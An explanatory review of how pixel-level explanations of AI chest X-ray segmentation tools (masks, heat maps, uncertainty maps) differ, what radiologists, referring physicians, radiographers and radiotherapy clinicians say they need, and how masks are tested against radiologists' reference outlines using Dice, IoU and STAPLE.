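# What clinicians need from pixel-level explanations of AI chest X-ray segmentation, and how those needs are tested

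## What the tool outputs and what a pixel-level explanation adds

A chest X-ray segmentation tool marks the pixels that its model assigns to a given structure or abnormality, such as the heart or a pocket of air beside the lung. The set of marked pixels is called a mask. A pixel-level explanation is a second image, usually laid over the same X-ray, meant to show why the model placed the mask where it did or the model's level of confidence in each part of it.

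The segmentation mask and the pixel-level explanation both appear on the clinician's screen as coloured shapes on a grey image, so they are easy to confuse, but they need different checks.

### From image to mask

*A Comprehensive Survey of Medical Image Segmentation* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes segmentation as a step that takes in a preprocessed image and returns a label for every pixel. For a chest X-ray, the software usually resizes the image and standardises its brightness, then a neural network trained on X-rays with known outlines computes the probability that each pixel belongs to the target. The pixels with probabilities above a threshold, often 0.5, form the mask.

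X-rays flatten a three-dimensional body onto a two-dimensional picture, so one pixel can lie over a rib, the heart and a strip of lung behind the heart. *FleXray* (Butoi, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues, 2026) presents a model that segments 60 anatomical structures in X-rays of the whole body. Because structures can share pixels, the model computes a separate probability map for each one and allows the masks to overlap. The paper's example overlays use a threshold of 0.5.

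Thresholding at 0.5 makes a pixel scored 0.51 look the same in the mask as one scored 0.99, while a pixel scored 0.49 is left out. The mask also depends on how the people who prepared the training labels defined the structure. Lung tissue extends behind the heart and below the dome of the diaphragm, so a label that includes every pixel with lung somewhere along the beam covers more than the lung fields a radiologist sees. Butoi and colleagues trimmed their lung labels to bring them closer to the lung masks in existing X-ray datasets. An outline that looks misplaced to a clinician may therefore reflect a different definition of "lung" rather than an error.

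Segmentation tools for the chest have three common kinds of target: anatomy, findings and devices.

The anatomy these tools outline is mostly the lungs and heart. From their masks, software can compute the cardiothoracic ratio, the greatest width of the heart divided by the greatest width of the chest, which clinicians use to judge whether a heart is enlarged. The procedure in *RadAgents* (2025) begins by finding the row of pixels where the heart mask is widest, and *AnyCXR* (2025) shows the measurement lines on its own heart outline. A worked case in *CXReasonAgent* (2026) has a heart 1,320 pixels wide in a chest 2,400 pixels wide, a ratio of 0.55. That paper's cut-off for enlargement is 0.50 when the beam enters from the patient's back (a PA image) and 0.55 when it enters from the front (an AP image, the usual view at the bedside). The example is exactly at the AP cut-off, so if the heart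 mask were one pixel narrower, the same heart would count as normal on an AP image.

Pneumothorax, air between the lung and the chest wall, is a finding that has received a great deal of attention. It can be life-threatening, and one treatment is a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out. The main attraction of automation here is speed. *Pneumothorax detection in chest radiographs* (Rueckel, Huemmer and colleagues, 2021) found that radiology reports on X-rays with a pneumothorax took an hour and a half on average at a hospital in Munich, although reading the image was estimated to take only one or two minutes. Software that detects the air can move the image up the queue, and a mask shows the doctor where to look.

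Devices are the tubes, lines and catheters that cross many hospital X-rays. *PCXR-Copilot* (2026), a system for children's chest X-rays, segments them and then uses the device mask to paint them out of the image. It also measures how much the devices overlap the lungs.

### Four pictures that can look alike

Someone reading an X-ray with AI assistance may meet any of four overlays.

| Picture | Value at each pixel | Reader's question | What the reader can check by eye |
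|---|---|---|---|
| Mask | In or out | Where is the pneumothorax? | Whether the outline follows the edge of the air |
| Heat map for the mask | Estimated influence on the mask | Which parts of the image led the model to put the mask there? | Only whether the highlighted area seems sensible |
| Uncertainty map | How unsure the model is of its label | Which parts of the mask deserve a second look? | Whether the unsure areas are also hard to read on the X-ray |
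| Classifier's heat map, presented as an outline | Estimated influence on a score for the whole image | Which regions raised the score for "pneumothorax"? | Only whether the highlighted area seems sensible |

In the right-hand column, the mask differs from the rest. A radiologist can check a mask against the X-ray because the edge of a collapsed lung is visible there, even if it is faint. A heat map for the mask has to be checked against the model's computation, which the X-ray doesn't show.

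Published papers fairly often fail to distinguish between these pictures. The 2020 paper on *CheXLocNet*, a pneumothorax segmentation model, includes a figure captioned "Interpreting network predictions" that shows the model's output probabilities in red. The red area is the mask before thresholding. It shows the probability the model assigned to each pixel, but not what in the image led to that probability.

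A probability map differs from an uncertainty map, although a probability near 0.5 does look like doubt. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (2026), a review for radiologists, treats probability as a measure of how strongly the model favours an answer, and uncertainty as an estimate of how far to trust that answer. A model can assign a probability of 0.98 to a pixel it has labelled wrongly. Uncertainty methods try to detect such cases, for example by comparing the answers of several separately trained models.

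Some authors offer a mask as the explanation of a classifier, a model that only outputs whether a finding is present. *Medical Imaging Fusing Vision Transformer* (2026), on cancer of the larynx, pairs a classifier with outlines from MedSAM, a general-purpose medical segmentation model. The outlines show where MedSAM finds a structure, but not whether the classifier relied on those pixels, even if the two models share a type of network. *No Masks Needed* (2025) instead converts a classifier's explanation into a mask, so the developers don't have to label images pixel by pixel. In *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (2026), physicians saw chest X-ray diagnoses with either a heat map or a rectangular box, both labelled "AI Explanation". The box looks like something a colleague might have drawn and gives the location of the disease, so it is closer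 to an output than to a reason for the diagnosis.

A classifier's heat map is also much coarser than it looks. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, used Grad-CAM, a standard heat-map method, on a convolutional network. The map starts as a grid of 10 by 10 values, which software enlarges to the image's 320 by 320 pixels, so each original value covers a block of 32 by 32 pixels. The smooth contour on the screen comes from this enlargement and is unsuitable for measuring a thin rim of air.

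Heat maps for segmentation models have a different weakness. *Leveraging Causal Reasoning Method for Explaining Medical Image Segmentation Models* (2026) criticises some existing methods for doing little more than highlighting the segmented area again. To be useful to the clinician, a heat map has to show something the mask doesn't, such as a drain outside the segmented area that the model relied on.

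### Plausible and faithful explanations

The review for radiologists distinguishes plausibility from faithfulness, which are often confused when a heat map looks good. Plausibility is how well an explanation agrees with what a clinician would expect to see, while faithfulness is how well it agrees with what actually drove the model's output. A clinician can judge plausibility by looking at the explanation, but judging faithfulness requires comparing it with the model's decision process.

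A tool might correctly outline a small pneumothorax at the top of a patient's right lung but depend on a chest drain lower down, so that the mask disappears if someone paints the drain out of the image and runs the tool again. A heat map whose bright area follows the edge of the lung, where a radiologist would look, would then be plausible but unfaithful, because it wouldn't show that the model depends on the drain. This can happen because some methods respond mainly to edges and textures in the image. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* cites an experiment by Adebayo and colleagues in which several methods kept producing similar heat maps after the researchers progressively replaced the model's learned parameters with random ones.

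For the same patient and model, another method highlights the drain. This map looks wrong to the radiologist because a drain is not a pneumothorax, but it is the faithful one of the two. It is also more valuable because it exposes a shortcut, which is a feature that predicts the label in the training data without being the disease. Drains are used to treat pneumothorax, so a model can learn to look for the drain instead. The tool matters most for patients with an untreated pneumothorax, who have no drain.

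The published examples of this second sort of heat map come from classifiers. *Generalization of Artificial Intelligence Models in Medical Imaging* (2022) describes a pneumothorax classifier that raised false alarms, with heat maps that were brightest over the tips of drainage catheters. *Attention-based Saliency Maps Improve Interpretability of Pneumothorax Classification* (2023) shows heat maps beside the true outlines of pneumothoraces. Some highlight the air, some a chest tube, and others a different abnormality. A bright spot on a tube does not by itself prove that the model used a shortcut, because a map that looks wrong may also be unfaithful to the model. The false alarms over catheters are stronger evidence, since a model that had learned to associate catheters with pneumothorax would be expected to make that mistake.

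According to the review, the plausible but unfaithful map is the more worrying kind, because nobody can tell it from a faithful one by looking at it. A strange-looking map at least prompts radiologists to question it, but they have no visual cue that a reassuring map deserves suspicion.

A mask can be wrong even when its heat map is both plausible and faithful, for instance when the model mistakes a skin fold for the edge of the lung and the map highlights the fold. Chapagai and colleagues found that when their classifiers wrongly reported a finding, the heat map was usually as anatomically plausible as for a correct report. However, they measured plausibility loosely, by the map's concentration within the chest, and a stricter measure might better distinguish wrong reports from correct ones.

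### Dice, IoU and hit rate

Researchers score masks and heat maps against a reference annotation, the outline or box that radiologists have drawn. Two of the usual measures count shared pixels. With A for the reference and B for the mask:

- Dice = 2 × (pixels in both) ÷ (pixels in A + pixels in B)
- IoU, or intersection over union = (pixels in both) ÷ (pixels in A or B or both)

Suppose the reference has 100 pixels, the mask has 100, and they share 80. Dice is (2 × 80) ÷ (100 + 100), or 0.80. The two shapes together cover 120 pixels, so IoU is 80 ÷ 120, or 0.67. Both measures run from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical shapes, and IoU is lower than Dice at every point in between. A Dice of 0.80 in one paper and an IoU of 0.67 in another can describe the same performance.

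A heat map has no edge, so a researcher must choose a threshold before counting pixels, and that choice affects the IoU. For a reference of 100 pixels, a thresholded map that covers 300 pixels, including the whole reference, has an IoU of 100 ÷ 300, or 0.33. A higher threshold might leave 120 pixels, 90 of them inside the reference, and the IoU of the same heat map would then be 90 ÷ 130, or 0.69.

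The hit rate, which does not depend on the threshold, is the share of cases in which the heat map's highest point falls inside the reference annotation. The map of 300 pixels scores a hit if its peak lies among the 100 reference pixels and a miss if it lies among the other 200. The size and shape of the map make no difference. Across 520 findings, Chapagai and colleagues report a hit rate of 0.575 for Grad-CAM on their convolutional network, against 0.888 for radiologists who marked one representative point each. A hit is easier to score when the reference is a box, because a box around a thin crescent of air also includes much ordinary lung.

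Comparing a mask with a radiologist's outline is the right test, because a mask is a claim about location. The same comparison measures a heat map's plausibility, not its faithfulness. In the drain example, the faithful map would have an IoU of about 0 and count as a miss, while the unfaithful map would have a good IoU and count as a hit.

### Evidence from classifiers and evidence from segmentation

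Most of the published evidence on explanations concerns classifiers. *Leveraging Causal Reasoning Method for Explaining Medical Image Segmentation Models* makes this point about medical imaging in general, and Dagnaw, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Biomedical Image Analysis*, note that one earlier review of the field covered classification but not segmentation. Even an experiment that uses a segmentation dataset may be testing a classifier. For example, *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) uses a public pneumothorax segmentation dataset but reduces every mask to a label, which is positive if the mask contains any pixels.

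A classifier produces one score per finding, and its heat map explains that score. A segmentation model produces a value for every pixel, so someone has to choose whether the heat map should explain the whole mask, a stretch of its border or a single point. Because of this difference, a hit rate from a classifier study does not predict how a heat map for a mask would score.

Classifiers and segmentation models are also trained differently. A classifier's training label records only whether a pneumothorax is present, so the model can match it by recognising a chest drain. A segmentation model is trained to mark where the air is, and a drain is a poor guide to the air's exact location. The drain could still help the model determine whether to draw a mask at all.

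The evidence that classifiers use drains as a shortcut is substantial but uneven. The usual measure is AUROC, the chance that the model scores a random positive image above a random negative one (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). In an often-cited result, Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found that a pneumothorax classifier scored 0.940 on images with drains and 0.770 on images without. Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays*, tested six newer models that had learned by matching images with text. Five did better on images with drains, on a measure suited to rare findings. Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In!*, trained a simple classifier on image features from one of those six models and found a much smaller gap, 0.840 against 0.812. However, some of their drain labels came from software,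 and three of the five images they inspected showed a drain despite the label "no drain".

The older study from Munich comes closest to connecting the two kinds of model. Rueckel and colleagues built systems that first estimate the outline of the pneumothorax as a mask and then compute a score for the whole image. In an intermediate version, 47% of the positive training images had outlines, and AUROC was 0.601 for pneumothoraces without a drain and 0.767 for those with one. In the final version, all positive training images had outlines, and the AUROCs were 0.831 and 0.892. The gap shrank from 0.17 to 0.06, and for pneumothoraces larger than 1 cm it was no longer statistically significant. More outlines were only one of the changes, as the final version also learned from images from additional hospitals, a few per cent of them from the test hospital. The AUROCs measure the accuracy of the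 whole-image score, not the quality of the mask.

The warning about drains may also apply to segmentation tools. That is worth testing, but there is no figure for the size of any effect. *Deep Learning-based Diagnosis and Localization of Pneumothorax on Portable Supine Chest X-ray*, which covers emergency and intensive care, included a segmentation-based system but cannot test this because it excluded all images with drainage tubes. To find out, a developer would have to score the masks separately for patients with and without drains.

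## What clinicians say they need

Research on what clinicians want from explanations mostly concerns classifiers, as does research on the explanations themselves. The main exception is radiotherapy, where clinicians routinely correct outlines drawn by software. Other studies covered diagnoses, risk scores or image quality, so their findings need some adapting before they apply to a mask on a chest X-ray.

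### Radiologists

In *Exploring Radiologists' Expectations of Explainable Machine Learning Models in Medical Image Analysis*, Ketabi, Wagner and colleagues (2026) asked 30 questions of 26 radiologists and 20 residents (doctors still training in radiology) at hospitals in one metropolitan area. Most worked in abdominal imaging or neuroimaging, and the group used CT and MRI most, so few of the answers are likely to come from chest X-ray specialists. The questions about explanations also concerned classifiers.

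Of the 46 respondents, 43 were interested in using machine learning at work. They mainly wanted it to manage workflow, do routine diagnostic tasks and flag urgent findings, and some added segmentation in their own words. Very few chose help with rare or difficult cases. A radiologist who uses a tool to get through routine images faster has little time to study a second picture for each one, so explanations need to be quick to read.

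When the researchers asked what would make a model explainable, 86% of radiologists with more than ten years' experience chose reliance on clinically relevant features and 79% chose heat maps, compared with 70% and 65% of residents. The groups differed most over standard scoring systems, such as the BI-RADS categories for breast imaging, which 86% of the senior radiologists but no residents wanted a model to offer. The senior group had only about 14 members, so 86% means 12 people, but the gap is still wide.

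A segmentation tool for chest X-rays can explain a finding by turning its mask into a measurement. A cardiothoracic ratio of 0.55 explains "enlarged heart" better than a bright patch over the heart does, and a radiologist can repeat the measurement by hand.

The votes for heat maps need some caution, because about half of the respondents had no significant experience with machine learning, and Ketabi and colleagues consider Grad-CAM and similar methods not very reliable. The respondents endorsed the idea of a picture showing what the model attends to, but they did not judge whether existing heat map methods actually show this.

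### Trust and willingness to use a tool

In the same survey, 42 of the 46 respondents called explainability a precondition of trust. Yet most also thought an unexplained model could have a place in their workflow if it consistently performed as well as radiologists. If everyone answered both questions, at least 20 respondents held both views, so the two results don't simply reflect disagreement between respondents.

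Some of the apparent contradiction comes from how the questions were worded. If a model consistently matches radiologists, clinicians already have much of the confidence that an explanation would otherwise have to provide. In practice, though, nobody can guarantee that the model is right about a particular image. Clinicians can also use a tool without trusting it if they can check each result, which is realistic for a mask but much harder for a classifier's score alone.

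The respondents' priorities are consistent with this. They ranked a model's performance first, its confidence in its results second and the quality of its explanations third. External validation, which tests a model on patients from hospitals that supplied none of its training data, was crucial to 78% of them. Prospective validation, in which researchers plan the test in advance and run the model on new patients as they arrive, was crucial to 74%. Researchers disagree about whether such evidence can replace an explanation.

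Explanations seem to matter most when the radiologist and the model disagree. Only three respondents said they would place no trust in a diagnosis that contradicted their own. Sixteen residents and ten senior radiologists said they would examine the model's explanation, and many of the senior radiologists would also ask a colleague or consult the literature. A tool that displays a heat map with every image may therefore show it mostly when it isn't needed.

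The senior radiologists worried more than the residents about biased training data (86% against 45%), but only half of them thought an explainable model would be better at revealing such bias, and the other half were unsure. Their doubt is reasonable, because a heat map reliably exposes a shortcut only if it is faithful to the model.

Ketabi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not treat the model's confidence as a major form of explanation when they designed the survey, although respondents ranked it above explanation quality. The survey therefore can't show whether radiologists would prefer an uncertainty map to a heat map, and this gap particularly affects segmentation tools.

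### Referring physicians and emergency physicians

A referring physician orders the X-ray and treats the patient, but usually depends on a radiologist to interpret the image. *CheXplain* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 39 referring physicians and 38 radiologists about chest X-rays. The referring physicians described the explanations they received from radiologists, and the radiologists described those they gave. The referring physicians also answered questions about an imagined "AI radiologist", because very few such tools were in clinical use at the time.

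Only a third of the referring physicians expressed trust in the AI radiologist, but 38 of 39 said they were likely to trust a human one. They would want an explanation mainly when they believed the AI was wrong or when they couldn't tell who was right. Ketabi and colleagues found much the same when they surveyed radiologists six years later. The referring physicians asked for markings on the X-ray showing the area of concern, and for comparisons with other patients.

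*CheXplain* distinguishes explanation from justification. An explanation describes how the model got from the image to its result, while a justification supports the result with outside evidence, such as the patient's earlier X-rays, a CT scan or similar cases. The paper recommends more explanation for radiologists and more justification for referring physicians. For example, a pneumothorax tool could justify its result by showing the masks from yesterday's and today's X-rays side by side, so the physician could see whether the amount of air had increased.

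The evidence about referring physicians is better than the evidence about radiologists. The survey's questions about AI went only to the referring physicians. One of the three physicians who helped design the prototype was a radiologist. Three paediatricians, an internist and two medical students tested the finished version.

That final test also shows why clinicians' approval is weak evidence of faithfulness. One participant praised the markings on the X-ray, saying "I can know where AI looked at to figure out the result". But the model had supplied only the list of findings. The markings and other supporting material came from the image dataset, clinical reports or a radiologist working with the team. The display gave two participants a clearer idea of the model, but it also led them to believe that the AI had analysed the patient's earlier X-rays, when it took only a single image as input.

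There is much less evidence about what emergency physicians need. Ketabi and colleagues mention a 2019 study by Tonekaboni and colleagues that interviewed 10 clinicians from intensive care and emergency departments, but it was not specific to medical images. Like referring physicians, emergency physicians treat the patient, often have one specific question, and may have to act before the radiologist's report arrives. The radiologist on the *CheXplain* design panel said that when a patient has chest pain, the physician is usually looking for a pneumothorax.

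An emergency physician would probably want the mask for that one finding, quickly, with a clear warning if it may be wrong. This is an inference from similar groups, whose members disagreed about speed. An allergist on the design panel would look only at the important abnormalities when in a hurry, while a medical student who tested the prototype wanted to see everything regardless.

### Comparing the output with one's own assessment

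Clinicians can't always say what explanations they need, though surveys rely on them to do so. For *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?*, Sporsem, Finserås and colleagues (2026) spent 18 months following the developers of a tool that estimates an infant's risk of cerebral palsy, a movement disorder, from a three-minute video. The developers began by asking clinicians at a Norwegian hospital what explanations they would need to trust the tool. The clinicians couldn't say, even when shown mock-ups.

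The developers then tried the tool on real patients and noted what the clinicians asked about. Three clinicians and nine infants took part, and a researcher spent 73 hours observing in the clinic. The team showed each prediction only after the clinicians had decided on treatment, to protect the infants' care.

The tool gave the first infant a risk of 1%, and the clinicians agreed and showed little interest. It also gave the second infant 1%, but the clinicians had noticed some slightly worrying signs. A specialist asked whether she could see what the model had seen in the video, because she wanted to know whether the model and the clinicians were "thinking alike". The developers concluded that she did not need technical details about the model.

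The team found a suitable format by watching the clinicians disagree with each other. One clinician replayed ten seconds of video until her colleagues saw the sign she had noticed. The team therefore added a graph of the predicted risk in each five-second window, so that clinicians could replay the high-risk parts. For the third infant, the graph rose near the end. The clinicians rewatched that part, noticed a clenched fist and judged for themselves how much it meant.

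Sporsem and colleagues call this kind of need an "evaluative requirement", meaning that the system has to present its evidence so that users can test its output against their own assessment. The graph consists only of more detailed predictions, so it meets the requirement without explaining how the model works.

A mask on a chest X-ray similarly replaces "pneumothorax, 76%" with a location that the radiologist can inspect. Sporsem and colleagues cite similar behaviour in diagnostic radiology, where Lebovitz and colleagues found that clinicians formed their own judgement of regions that an AI tool had highlighted on CT images. This evidence suggests that the first improvement to a classifier should be to add a good mask.

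An empty mask is hard to check because it has no outline to inspect. If the tool finds no pneumothorax but the radiologist suspects one, a map of the pixels that fell just below the threshold, or of those where the model's uncertainty was high, would give the radiologist somewhere to look.

The comparison can also mislead. The model put the eighth infant's risk at 76%, although the clinicians thought it was low. The specialist's first thought was "what did I miss?" She watched the video again and did a further movement assessment, on which the infant did rather poorly. The clinicians still saw no clear signs of cerebral palsy but decided to monitor the child more closely. The paper gives no later diagnosis, so it is unclear whether the extra attention was useful. Sporsem and colleagues warn that clinicians may project their own reasoning onto the model and give its output too much weight,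 and they note that the comparison takes extra time.

The study covered a single clinic with three users, and the hospital, the university and one author may benefit financially if the tool reaches the market. Its better-supported lesson is that developers will probably learn more about what should accompany a mask by watching radiologists use one than by sending them a questionnaire.

### Radiographers

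Radiographers take the images and are responsible for their technical quality. Champendal, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) held two focus groups with ten radiographers in western Switzerland for *User-centric eXplainable AI criteria for implementing AI-based denoising in PET/CT*. PET/CT scans show where a radioactive tracer collects in the body. The software they discussed produces a cleaner image, rather than a mask, by removing noise from the scan, so that the scan can take half as long.

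The researchers first showed AI-processed images that matched the full-length scan. The participants mentioned training, technical information, scientific articles and a confidence score, and one wanted nothing because of the workload. The researchers then showed images with errors. In one, the AI had removed the signal from a lymph node, and in another it had added a suspicious spot in the liver. After seeing these errors, all ten recommended a confidence score. Four also changed their minds about the scope of an explanation and now wanted it to cover the individual patient, either alone or alongside a general account of the algorithm.

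Champendal and colleagues conclude that radiographers need a short general explanation with a numerical confidence level for routine work, and a detailed explanation of the individual case when needed. This agrees with the radiologists' wish to examine an explanation when they disagree with the model. Ten volunteers are too few for the exact counts to mean much, but the change of mind suggests that survey answers may depend on whether participants have just seen the tool fail. Most surveys don't show them a failure.

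Only two radiographers were interested in heat maps, and both wanted them together with a number. One pointed out that people may disagree about whether a colour is pink or red, but not about a number. But the radiologist on the *CheXplain* panel wanted to know why the AI was 90% sure and not 100%. In response, *CheXplain* displayed other X-rays with the same finding, arranged by the model's probability, so that users could see what 90% looked like.

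A segmentation tool's confidence score also needs a definition. "90% confident" could mean a 90% chance that the patient has a pneumothorax, or an expected Dice score of 0.90 for the outline. A radiographer deciding whether to repeat an exposure and an emergency physician deciding whether to insert a drain could easily interpret it differently.

### Clinicians who review outlines in radiotherapy

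Planning radiotherapy requires outlines of the tumour and of the organs the radiation should spare. Software now draws many of these outlines, and clinicians check and correct them. Chaves-de-Plaza, Mody and colleagues (2022) did interviews and an observational study at two treatment centres in the Netherlands. They describe this checking as a bottleneck that takes clinicians between several minutes and an hour.

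These clinicians have a practical reason to want an uncertainty map: if it reliably marked the doubtful parts of an outline, they could concentrate on those. Yet *Impact of deep learning model uncertainty on manual corrections to MRI-based auto-segmentation* (2025) reports that clinicians rarely get to see such maps. According to an abstract in *Abstract Book PART II* (2026), published by the European radiotherapy society ESTRO, the maps are still absent from clinical practice, and data on how they influence decisions remain limited. It is still a hypothesis that they will shorten the review.

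Radiotherapy is closer to chest X-ray segmentation than the tasks in the classifier surveys are, because its users also judge outlines. But a radiotherapy outline runs through many slices of a three-dimensional scan, and its exact border affects where the radiation goes. A chest X-ray is a single image that takes little time to read, and the decision often depends on whether there is a pneumothorax and roughly how large it is. An uncertainty map that saves ten minutes in an hour-long radiotherapy review could well slow down the reading of a chest X-ray. A single warning for the whole mask, with the map available on request, might suit radiologists better.

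### From stated needs to testable claims

The explanations clinicians ask for may not help them. Many respondents hoped explanations would increase trust, but even that effect is inconsistent. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust in AI*, a systematic review, covers seven studies in medical imaging. Four found that explanations were associated with higher trust, two found little or no effect, and one reached no clear conclusion.

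Greater trust would not by itself show that explanations help clinicians, because a clinician who puts more trust in a wrong mask is worse off. In one of the studies in the review, Liu and colleagues surveyed 295 physicians in Taiwan and found that those who considered an AI's results more explainable were also more inclined to trust them. This is a link between two opinions, and it does not show whether the physicians' decisions improved.

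Ketabi and colleagues propose measuring four things in an explanation: its agreement with clinical evidence, its fidelity to the model, its stability across conditions such as different scanners, and its effect on radiologists' performance. A segmentation tool also needs a test of the mask itself. Confidence and working time belong on the list too, since clinicians in several of the studies raised them. The table lists each need as a claim that a study could disprove.

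| Need | Who raised it | Testable claim | Suitable test |
|---|---|---|---|
| The outline is right | Radiologists, who ranked performance first (Ketabi and colleagues) | The mask agrees with a radiologist's outline about as well as a second radiologist's outline does | Dice or IoU on X-rays that the model has not seen |
| The map shows what the model used | Radiologists who wanted to check which features determine the output (Ketabi and colleagues) | Changing the highlighted area alters the mask more than changing an equally large area elsewhere | Edit the image, run the model again and compare the masks |
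| The tool signals doubt | All ten radiographers, after seeing errors (Champendal and colleagues) | Masks that the tool marks as doubtful are wrong more often than the rest | Rank cases by the tool's uncertainty and count the errors at each level |
| The display helps me catch errors | Clinicians who compared predictions with their own assessment (Sporsem and colleagues) | With the display, clinicians correct more wrong masks and do not spoil more right ones | A reading study that includes known errors, with and without the display |
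| It fits my working time | Referring physicians (*CheXplain*) and radiographers (Champendal and colleagues) | Reading and correcting with the display takes no longer than without it | Timed readings under normal workload |
| It holds at my hospital | The 78% who considered external validation crucial (Ketabi and colleagues) | The results above stay within a stated margin at a hospital that supplied no training data | External validation, followed by a prospective study on site |

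## Testing the mask against radiologists' outlines

Of the needs in the table above, a correct outline is the most direct to test. A radiologist outlines the same structure, and software compares that outline with the mask. But two radiologists rarely draw identical outlines, so researchers also have to measure how much competent readers differ before they can call a mask wrong.

### Building the reference outline

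The result can depend on which patients are chosen. In *CheXmask*, Gaggion, Mosquera and colleagues (2023) published 657,566 sets of lung and heart masks that a model had drawn on five public collections of chest X-rays. They checked the masks on 50 images from each collection: 10 spread across the range of an automatic quality score, 20 chosen at random, and 20 with disease or devices that make outlining harder. This sample has a higher share of hard cases than a hospital would normally see, so the average score may be lower than in routine use, but the sample is also more likely to expose failures.

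The readers then need a shared definition of the target. Gaggion and colleagues report that some annotators outline only the air-filled part of the lungs, while others include areas that infection has made opaque. Definitions of the heart vary too. *In search of truth* (2025) compared AI models on chest CT and found that their heart masks agreed, with a Dice score above 0.95, once the researchers excluded one model that drew the heart as a single compact shape.

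At least two readers should outline each image without seeing each other's work. *Deep Learning-based Diagnosis and Localization of Pneumothorax on Portable Supine Chest X-ray*, a study from Taipei, assigned two of its ten emergency physicians to each image. It also helps to have a reader repeat the task, because a model can't be expected to closely match marks that readers can't reproduce themselves. In *Image augmentation and automated measurement of endotracheal-tube-to-carina distance on chest radiographs*, two intensive care doctors marked the position of the breathing tube's tip, and one of them marked the same images again ten days later.

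To merge the outlines into one reference annotation, the readers can discuss their differences until they agree, or a senior colleague can settle them. In the Taipei study, an experienced lung and intensive care specialist reviewed every image and adjusted the annotations where necessary. In *Automated segmentation and diagnosis of pneumothorax on chest X-rays* (2020), three medical students drew the outlines and a radiologist revised them. With three or more readers, researchers can instead take a majority vote, keeping each pixel that more than half of the readers marked.

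STAPLE, a statistical method that Warfield, Zou and Wells published in 2004, combines readers' outlines and gives more weight to the more reliable readers. It starts from a provisional reference and estimates each reader's sensitivity (the share of the target's pixels that the reader marked) and specificity (the share of other pixels that the reader left unmarked). It then uses these estimates to compute the probability that each pixel belongs to the target, updates the estimates, and repeats both steps until the values settle.

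Suppose reader A has a sensitivity and specificity of 0.95, while readers B and C each have a sensitivity of 0.60 and a specificity of 0.70. Only A marks a pixel that had an even chance of being inside the target. The chance of this pattern of marks is 0.95 × 0.40 × 0.40 = 0.152 if the pixel is inside and 0.05 × 0.70 × 0.70 = 0.0245 if it is outside. The probability that the pixel is inside is 0.152 ÷ (0.152 + 0.0245), or 0.86, so STAPLE keeps it, although a majority vote would drop it.

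*Manual segmentation of opacities and consolidations on CT of long COVID patients* used STAPLE to estimate a consensus among three annotators who had marked quite different amounts of lung. But STAPLE relies only on the readers' outlines, so if two readers mistake a skin fold for the edge of the lung and the third doesn't, it may rate the third as the unreliable one.

### How closely readers agree

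The two physicians who checked the *CheXmask* sample agreed closely on lungs, with an average Dice between 0.962 and 0.983 depending on the collection. Their average for hearts was between 0.918 and 0.951. The two annotators in the Taipei study agreed less on pneumothorax, with a Dice of 0.669 overall, 0.756 for the largest third of pneumothoraces and 0.616 for the smallest third.

Part of this gap arises because missing the same number of pixels lowers Dice more for a small structure than for a large one. If one reader leaves out 200 pixels of a lung that covers 20,000, Dice is (2 × 19,800) ÷ (19,800 + 20,000), or 0.995. Leaving out 200 pixels of a pneumothorax that covers 400 gives a Dice of (2 × 200) ÷ (200 + 400), or 0.67. Most pneumothoraces are small. In SIIM-ACR, a public collection with pneumothorax masks drawn by radiologists, the median mask covers 0.8% of the image, according to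 *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026).

The rest of the gap comes from the images and how the annotators marked them. The Taipei patients were lying down, which spreads the air differently and often leaves no clear edge to trace. The annotators therefore divided each image into a 10-by-10 grid and drew a box around the visible air in each cell. Radiologists who trace the edge of the lung on upright X-rays might agree more closely, so 0.669 is not a general figure for agreement on pneumothorax.

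Readers can also agree that a finding is present but disagree about its location. In *Inter- and Intra-Observer Agreement When Using a Diagnostic Labeling Scheme* (Li, Pehrson and colleagues, 2022), six radiologists labelled 100 chest X-rays. Pneumothorax was one of the few specific labels on which they agreed fairly well, but this was agreement on the label, not the location. *PatchChestCT* measured agreement on both presence and location for nine other abnormalities on chest CT. Agreement on presence averaged 0.921 on a chance-corrected scale, while the average Dice for location was 0.477. The two scales aren't directly comparable, but high agreement on a diagnosis doesn't guarantee a consistent outline to test against.

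### How current masks compare with readers

The table sets Dice scores for masks beside the agreement between readers, where the study measured it.

| Target | Mask against reference | Reader against reader | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lungs, five collections (Gaggion and colleagues) | 0.949 to 0.982 | 0.962 to 0.983 | Both readers corrected the model's own outlines |
| Heart, same images | 0.912 to 0.979 | 0.918 to 0.951 | Both readers corrected the model's own outlines |
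| Pneumothorax, patients lying down (Taipei study) | 0.681 | 0.669 | Leaves out every pneumothorax the system missed |
| Smallest third of those pneumothoraces | 0.558 | 0.616 | Leaves out every pneumothorax the system missed |

The lung and heart results are the better evidence for external validation. The model behind *CheXmask* was trained on 911 images, none from four of the five collections in the test. In all four, its lung masks agreed with the readers' outlines almost as closely as the readers agreed with each other.

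The pneumothorax masks come from the segmentation-based system in the Taipei study. The researchers tested it at the same hospital on images from a later year, which is a weaker test than using images from another hospital. The paper describes its systems as similar to or better than human readers for every size of pneumothorax, but that description is too favorable for the smallest ones.

A mask can score higher than the agreement between readers without being more accurate than their outlines. Two readers who make different errors in tracing the true edge will differ more from each other than from an outline that averages their errors. The Taipei study compared the system's masks with the reviewed reference, but compared the annotators with each other. A fairer test would score both the model and each reader against a reference built from the other readers' outlines.

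Newer results for pneumothorax are lower, though not directly comparable. Li, Dapamede and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Quality and Adaptability of Medical Foundation Models*, trained and tested nine models on SIIM-ACR. Eight had been pretrained on large image collections, and the ninth, trained from scratch, had the highest Dice for pneumothorax, at 0.478. The paper describes these scores in one place as results for pneumothorax in general and in another as results for the smallest quarter of pneumothoraces. A score of 0.478 would be much more worrying if it applied to pneumothoraces of all sizes. The paper doesn't report agreement between readers or results from a second dataset.

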